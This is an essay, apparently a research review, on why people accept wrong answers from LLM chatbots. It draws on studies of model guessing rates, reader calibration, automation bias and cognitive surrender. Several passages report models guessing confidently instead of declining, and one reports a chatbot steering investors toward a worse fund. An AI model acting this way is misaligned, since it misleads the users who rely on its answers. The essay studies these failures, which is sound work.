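### How training separates fluency from knowledge

Most people who write at length about a subject, such as visa rules, know something about it, and people who know nothing about it rarely publish a page saying that they don't know. An LLM trained to predict such writing therefore learns what an informed answer looks like on almost any subject, and it can imitate one even when it hasn't learned the facts.

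Tuning may make a chatbot's answers even more convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, point out that people who compare answers during tuning tend to prefer long, detailed ones, so models learn to write them. They also suggest that the way LLMs generate text plays a part, since each piece depends on what comes before. Once a model has written "The answer is A", the most likely continuation is an argument for A, even if the model gave A only a slightly higher probability than B. They did not test either explanation.

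The tests developers use can also reward models for guessing. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average.

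Leading models now differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often a model that doesn't know a fact gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. In November 2026, this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). In October, the Chinese news site Huxiu reported much lower rates for two Google models, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？*, 2026).

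Suppose each of these models gets half of a set of questions right and, on the rest, either guesses wrongly or declines to answer. The table shows what share of the answers each model gives are right.

| Model | Guesses when it doesn't know | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 63% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 96% |

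In this example, Argon's giving an answer is good evidence that the answer is right, because Argon nearly always declines when it doesn't have the right one. An answer from Astra is much weaker evidence. But the two answers might sound equally confident, and someone who reads only one can't tell whether that model usually declines when it doesn't have the right answer.

A model that knows more may still guess. Astra had the second-best score for factual knowledge in Artificial Analysis' tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes part of the model's progress to less guessing, but Carbon, Argon's stronger successor, guesses more. The guessing rates come from tests at different effort settings and don't show how often each model misleads people in everyday use.

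### What readers can tell from an answer

Steyvers and colleagues measured how well a language model's explanations convey its uncertainty to readers. They recorded the probability that each of three models assigned to its own answers. Then 122 people each read 40 of the models' explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

The researchers summarised both sets of estimates with the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

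| Model | Questions | Model's own probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | Short answer | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities were a fairly good guide to which answers were right, but their explanations conveyed little of this. Readers were only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones than if they had guessed. People who thought they knew more about a subject were not clearly better at judging the answers on it.

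Readers also tended to overestimate how often the models were right. This result is less convincing, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so a reader who reasonably expected better would have looked overconfident. But the choice of questions can't explain why readers did so much worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, since both were measured on the same questions.

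In a further experiment with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically ran to between 64 and 115 words, the short ones to between 24 and 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest. Among people, a long explanation is often a sign of knowledge, because it is hard to say much about a subject one doesn't know, but an LLM can write 100 words about anything.

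People are sometimes less confident after reading an LLM's explanation than after reading other material. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged whether claims were true. Those who read an LLM's explanations were less confident than those who read retrieved evidence, both when they were right and when they were wrong. But both groups were still too confident when they were wrong, with average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

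### Getting chatbots to express doubt

A model's wording would again be useful evidence if it reflected the model's uncertainty. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment on medical questions, phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely on the answers less and helped them get more questions right.

In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues found that readers understand degrees of doubt. "I am somewhat sure" lowered readers' confidence compared with "I am sure", and "I am not sure" lowered it more. To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its own probabilities, the researchers kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, using cut-off points chosen to work well. Readers' estimates were then closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Nobody used a chatbot that worked this way, so the benefit in practice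 could be smaller.

The better-matched wording did not help people get more of the multiple-choice questions right. They had learned when to doubt the model but didn't know the right answer themselves.

A chatbot's expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and expresses doubt in 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. A reader can then be about 73% sure of an answer without a warning and only 22% sure of one with it. If the model expressed doubt equally often in both, the warning wouldn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes doesn't help with this either, because it appears with every answer.

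Developers may worry that a chatbot that admits doubt will seem incompetent. In Tenney's research, a mistake did less damage to a witness who had admitted being unsure, which suggests that admitting doubt could also protect a chatbot's reputation. To test this, researchers could compare a chatbot that expresses doubt when it is warranted with one that never does, have both make the same mistakes, and measure how much people believe each one afterwards.

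### What the Media Equation leaves out

The Media Equation predicts how people respond to social cues, but not whether those cues are reliable. Two people might respond the same way to a fluent, confident answer, even if one uses a model that rarely guesses and the other uses one that often does. Only the second may be trusting the chatbot too much, and the Media Equation would not predict this difference even if it described both responses correctly.

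Reeves and Nass could reply that carrying over habits learned from people is just what their account describes. One could add to their evolutionary argument that, for most of human history, anything that could explain a subject well had usually learned about it. Applying that rule to an LLM would be a good example of mindlessness.

Recent evidence suggests that people carry over other habits of conversation to chatbots. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 students short scenarios that involved ChatGPT's voice function. In one, the chatbot tells a student called Hannah that the cafeteria is open, but she finds the doors locked and tells it, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The recording used a neutral tone, and the chatbot couldn't have known about the doors. Participants still expected it to detect the sarcasm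 and reply accordingly.

People also overestimate what other people will understand, because they forget that a listener doesn't know what they know. About two-thirds of the students in Petrasch and Jucks's study had extensive experience with chatbots, so experience had not eliminated the mistake. But Petrasch and Jucks had no comparison group judging a human listener, so they can't show whether people expect a chatbot to understand as much as a person would. The students also judged what a chatbot would understand, not whether to believe it.

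The reply reasonably explains why people might respond to fluency in a machine, but explaining why this misleads them requires facts about how LLMs work. It also assumes that the response is mindless. A reader may instead reason deliberately from a false premise, thinking, "This is detailed, so it's probably right."

Researchers could separate these possibilities by showing people polished and clumsy versions of the same answers. Half the participants would first learn, with examples, that the model writes equally well whether its answer is right or wrong. This information should remove most of the polished version's advantage if people are making a deliberate inference, but make little difference if they are responding mindlessly.

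### Easy reading with no speaker

Fluent writing can also seem true just because it is easy to read. This effect of processing fluency occurs even when no one seems to be speaking.

In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate the truth of plausible statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Statements that appeared in every session seemed truer to the students over time, whether or not they were true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and a common explanation is that people find repeated statements easier to take in and mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz varied ease of reading more directly by displaying statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often.

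A social response can't readily explain these results, because a statement in dark blue is no more like a person than one in pale yellow. People may also believe chatbots partly because their prose is usually clear and well organised. Chatbots also repeat themselves. In an example from Steyvers and colleagues, the model gives its answer, explains it and then states it again. Longer explanations leave more room for repetition, so repetition might partly explain why people found them more convincing, although longer texts also take more effort to read.

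If an experiment makes a chatbot's wording smoother and people believe it more, that alone does not show a social effect. To show one, researchers would need to present smooth and awkward versions of the same answers both in a chat and on a reference page. If smooth wording raises belief equally in both, processing fluency is enough to explain the result. If it has a larger effect in the chat, something about the conversation is probably contributing.

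Processing fluency can't explain every result either. Anderl and colleagues found that people believed conversational answers more than an encyclopedia page, even though the answers were harder to take in.

### Does a chatbot give its word?

Philosophers call it testimony when people tell others something and expect to be believed on that basis. Sperber and colleagues explain that a speaker who asserts something commits to providing genuine information and offers that commitment as a reason to believe what they say. For example, someone who tells a friend that there is a seashell in their pocket, instead of taking it out to show them, gives the friend only their word. Philosophers disagree about whether an LLM can give its word in this way.

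In *AI Assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn make a strong case that language models such as ChatGPT don't make assertions. They argue that a system can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing the world and the people who deal with it can sanction it. They think some tuned models may meet the first requirement, but that none meets the second. A user can complain to ChatGPT or stop using it, but this doesn't hold the model responsible for what it said, as it would a person. On this view, an answer from ChatGPT is more like a thermometer reading. It may be accurate, but people need evidence that the instrument works before they rely on it.

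The best counterargument is that people can learn from speakers who don't believe what they say. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey imagines a teacher who rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately because that is her job. Her pupils still gain knowledge from her. If this is because her statements are reliable, an LLM that reliably gives the right visa rule could pass on knowledge too. Ruth Millikan similarly treats testimony as perception by proxy, which needs no more justification than seeing something for oneself. Sperber and colleagues describe and criticise her view.

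Lackey's teacher does not fully answer the objection about sanctions, since she could lose her job for teaching the subject badly. But a company can be accountable for what its chatbot tells people. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel suggest in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022) that artificial speakers can perform speech acts as proxies for their human creators. A Canadian tribunal came to a similar practical conclusion in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements, but the tribunal ordered it to compensate the customer.

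This idea fits an airline's chatbot describing the airline's own fares better than it fits ChatGPT describing Chile's visa rules. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not vouch for individual answers, so the case against treating a general chatbot's answers as testimony seems stronger. A reader can still be right to believe those answers, but only on the grounds that they are reliable.

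The dispute matters less when an answer includes reasons that readers can check. Grice noticed that someone who presents a logical argument wants people to be persuaded by the premises rather than by trust in the speaker. When GPT-4o argued people out of conspiracy theories in Boissin and colleagues' experiment, its facts and evidence may have persuaded them in the same way. But no one can work out by reasoning alone whether Chile requires a visa, so travellers have to rely on the chatbot or look up the rule.

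## Could convenience and a good track record explain it instead?

People could accept a chatbot's wrong answers even if it didn't seem human. Checking what it says about a visa rule takes time, and someone whose chatbot has usually been right may see little reason to bother. Even a careful reader may not know enough to spot a mistake.

### Saving effort

Judging an answer takes more work than accepting it, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) points out about AI writing suggestions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball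 costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 359 people each answered seven puzzles. About two-thirds could choose to consult GPT-4o in a chat window beside the question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

People opened the chat for just over half the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. The second figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot gives a better estimate. People without access to the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with access solved 31.5% of those it got wrong. If the chatbot affected answers only when people opened the chat, its wrong answers lowered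 accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 percentage points (14.3 ÷ 0.528).

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. But most of the overconfidence was there already, since confidence exceeded accuracy by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 points with it.

The evidence that people were saving effort is mixed. A 30-second limit should make a shortcut more attractive, but in the second experiment people opened the chat for 50% of puzzles with the limit and 54% without it. Consulting a chatbot also takes time, though, so this result doesn't rule out effort-saving. Across the three experiments, the chatbot's errors had less effect on people who enjoy effortful thinking, which fits the idea that the others were avoiding effort. The errors also had less effect on people who did well on a short intelligence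 test, but they may have been better at spotting the errors.

Shaw and Nave argue that surrender involves more than saving effort, because people treat fluent, confident output as authoritative and so scrutinise it less. But they counted anyone who adopted a wrong answer as having surrendered, even if that person had thought hard about it and was still convinced. They also gave everyone with access the same chatbot, without varying its humanlike cues, so the experiments can't show whether a less humanlike one would have misled fewer people.

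Pressure at work can have a similar effect. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), software engineering students described letting AI make decisions for them when they faced unfamiliar tools, deadlines they couldn't control and an expectation to use AI. Other students in the study never did. These are self-reports, but the pressures the students described had nothing to do with how human the AI seemed.

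People who only wanted to save effort would skip questions they couldn't answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports that people with access to an AI hardly ever did. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong.

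In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. Asking the AI and typing in its answer took more effort than leaving the question blank. People seem to have wanted to give an answer, and the AI was the easiest way to get one.

### When checking is worth the trouble

Accepting an answer without checking it can also be a sensible decision. Suppose that an answer is right with probability *p*, that a mistake costs *L*, and that a check costs *c* and always catches a mistake. Someone who doesn't check can expect to lose (1 − *p*) × *L* on average, so checking pays only when

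(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*

If a mistake costs $20 and a check costs $2, a person should accept an answer that is 95% likely to be right, because the expected loss is only $1. At 80%, the expected loss is $4, so the person should check. At 90%, accepting and checking are equally good.

If 95 of 100 answers are right, someone who never checks accepts five wrong answers and loses 100 units, while someone who checks everything accepts none and spends 200 units on checking. An experimenter who counted only accepted errors would say the first person trusted the chatbot too much, even though that person made the better choice.

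The same rule can show that someone should have checked. If being stranded at an airport is 100 times as bad as having to read an embassy's website, a traveller should check a chatbot's visa advice unless it is more than 99% likely to be right. A track record that justifies accepting the chatbot's answers about films may therefore not justify accepting its advice about visas.

People can follow this rule and still trust a chatbot too much if their estimate of *p* is too high. In some of the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense for anyone more than 50% sure of being right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100 when money was at stake. If that was their estimated chance of being right, they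 expected to gain about 5 cents per question. They lost about 6, because only 17% of their answers were right.

The researchers argue that relying on an AI that is usually wrong can't be sensible delegation. But the participants didn't know that the questions had been chosen to make it fail. Newer models that the researchers tried often got most of the film questions right, so someone used to models like those could have had good reason to expect a right answer.

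Most experiments have used older models or made the model give wrong answers, so it is hard to say whether people's estimates match the accuracy of today's chatbots. For some questions, *p* may now be so high that checking does harm. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists diagnosis and treatment recommendations among the tasks on which LLMs reportedly outperform physicians. A doctor who is wrong more often than the AI could add errors by overruling it. But models still differ greatly in how often they guess instead of declining to answer, so a user who applies one estimate to every chatbot and subject will trust some answers too much and others too little.

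People sometimes make both mistakes in the same task. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, which is reasonable if its confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. But they changed their judgements too little in response to its predictions, largely because they were too sure of their own information.

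### Mistakes that users can't see

A check helps only if it finds the mistake, so a check that catches a share *d* of mistakes is worth making only when (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*. With *c* and *L* unchanged and *p* at 80%, someone who would catch fewer than half the mistakes is better off not checking. People who know little about a subject are less likely to find mistakes in an answer, so they also have less reason to check it.

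In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by working out which had more cargo space for its length. Some used an ordinary search engine that returned links, and others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. The researchers made the tool unable to hold a conversation so that it would differ less from the search engine.

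The tool cut the average time per task from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On the first four tasks, its users did about as well as the people with the search engine (95% and 92% correct). On the fifth, the tool tended to mix up two figures for a car's cargo space, one with the seats up and one with the seats down. Only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of people with the search engine.

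Every user followed the tool, so the 27 people who got a wrong answer chose the wrong car and the 24 who got accurate answers chose the right one. None of the 27 asked again to check the answer. Users of the tool rated their results as no less reliable than users of the search engine did. The tool had worked well on the four tasks they had just completed, and its fifth answer showed no obvious sign of being worse.

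In a second experiment with 120 people, the researchers highlighted in red the figures that the model had given a low probability. This raised accuracy on the difficult task from 26% to 53%, or to 58% when the tool also highlighted reliable figures in green. Many people who saw the warnings asked a follow-up question, so they were willing to check once they knew where to look. Checking was unusually easy, though, because the researchers had supplied the tool with the correct figures for any follow-up question.

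Ignorance can't explain every error people accepted. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments without money at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. Some of the right answers without the AI were probably lucky guesses, but others must have come from people who knew or half-remembered the film. The AI seems to have led people like them to give up a right answer.

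Professionals also follow wrong advice in their own field. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

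The physicians who got only sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got some flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three flawed cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing good advice rather than getting bad advice. A physician should recognise bad advice more easily than a traveller, but expertise and training were not enough to prevent the harm.

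### Wrong advice from machines that don't talk

People also accept wrong advice from machines that don't act like people. Researchers first described this in aviation and call it automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. In flight simulations in the 1990s, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people sometimes followed a wrong instruction from an automated aid even though accurate instruments contradicted it.

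*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists thought an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
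|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions were only categories on a scale, with no greeting or "I", so it is hard to attribute this result to a social response. The system's good start may have mattered more. After ten correct suggestions in a row, someone who knew nothing about the system beforehand could reasonably estimate a 92% chance that the next would be correct (11 ÷ 12, by a standard formula). In the rest of the experiment, only 70% of the suggestions were correct. But the radiologists could also see the mammograms, and the very experienced ones were better at using that evidence.

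*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which the advice was only a grade. More than 1,300 Greek teachers reviewed student work with a deliberately wrong grade, which they were told came from either an AI or another teacher. When the grade was too harsh, the teachers' corrected marks were 22% further from the right one if they thought an AI had given it than if they thought another teacher had. When it was too lenient, the supposed source made no detectable difference.

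The machine heuristic might explain why teachers deferred to a harsh machine, but not why they deferred no more than usual to a lenient one. Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. Teachers who described themselves as confident with technology were among the least likely to correct the machine's harsh grades, so unfamiliarity is not a good explanation either.

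Automation bias is not universal. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight and, on average, performed no better with them. The radiologists might have trusted the AI more if they had first seen it get ten cases right.

These experiments show that people can trust a machine too much even when it gives no social cues, but not that social cues have no effect. Similarly, people who have never smoked can get lung cancer, even though smoking causes it. A chatbot could mislead some people for the same reasons as a silent decision aid, and mislead others because it is friendly. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly.

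### How the effects compare

The odds of choosing the wrong car were about 15 times as high with the LLM tool as with the search engine, but the LLM made a mistake and the search engine mostly didn't. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, which compared two ways of delivering the same mistake, a warm style doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. Most effects would look small next to the effect of seeing a wrong answer at all, so the gap between these results doesn't show that style matters little.

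Experiments that gave everyone access to the same faulty advice but varied something else allow a fairer comparison. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, some people received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right.

| What the researchers added | Wrong answers accepted or wrong choices made | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| Warm style (Yazan and colleagues) | Up from 35% to 53% | Multiplied by about 2 |
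| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | Down from 80% to 58% | Divided by about 4 |
| Red and green highlighting (Spatharioti and colleagues) | Down from 74% to 42% | Divided by about 4 |

Giving people a reason to check or showing them where to look had a larger estimated effect than a warm style did, but the estimate for warmth is so imprecise that the difference is uncertain. Feedback after every answer is also far more than most chatbot users get.

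An adviser can also be persuasive in ways other than seeming human. In an online investment experiment reported in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot promoted the worse of two funds, which reduced the share of people who chose the better fund by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but less effectively. This shows that a more human adviser can be less convincing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of being human, because the chatbot may have given more or better arguments.

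### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about how often people accept wrong answers when a researcher removes humanlike cues, raises the stakes or shows people the system's past errors.

| Explanation | Humanlike cues removed | Stakes raised | Past errors shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| People respond socially | Falls if the cues suggested a credible person | Falls if people stop to think | Falls, as it would with a human adviser |
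| People save effort | No change if the answer is as easy to use | Falls | Little change, because checking is no easier |
| People rely on a good record | No change | Falls if checking is affordable | Falls as people lower their estimate of *p* |
| People can't tell | No change | Little change unless they can look up the answer | People doubt right and wrong answers alike |

Raising the stakes has had a modest effect. When Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people before every question of the 10 cents they could win or lose, people with the AI consulted it for an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They declined to answer 8% of questions instead of 2%, and the share they got right rose from 11% to 16%. The money didn't make people without the AI more accurate, so it seems to have worked by making people more willing to overrule the AI. This fits the idea that people relied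 on the AI to save effort, or because they had reason to trust it, better than the idea that nobody could have known the answers. But 10 cents matters much less than a missed flight, and larger stakes might have a larger effect.

In Shaw and Nave's experiment, paying people and giving them feedback made them more selective. They followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers but slightly more of its right ones (92%, up from 88%). If feedback had only lowered their trust in the chatbot, they should have followed fewer of both. People could evidently recognise some of the errors once they had a reason to try. The researchers introduced pay and feedback at the same time, so the result can't show which mattered.

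By contrast, most students in the experiment by Jones and colleagues adopted the assistant's next answer even after seeing it make four errors in a row. The questions may explain the difference. Anyone can check the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle by adding up the prices, but those students felt unsure about their final question.

The prediction about removing humanlike cues is the hardest to assess, because the experiments with silent decision aids and those with chatbots used different tasks and mistakes. Researchers could adapt the car task to test it. Everyone would receive the same figures, right for some pairs of cars and wrong for others, either from a friendly chatbot or in a bare table. Researchers would separately vary the payment for a right choice and whether people learned about earlier errors. If the table misled as many people as the chatbot did, convenience, track record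 and ignorance would be enough to explain the mistakes in this task. If the chatbot misled more people, even when the payment was high and they had learned about its earlier errors, something about its manner would have to explain the difference.
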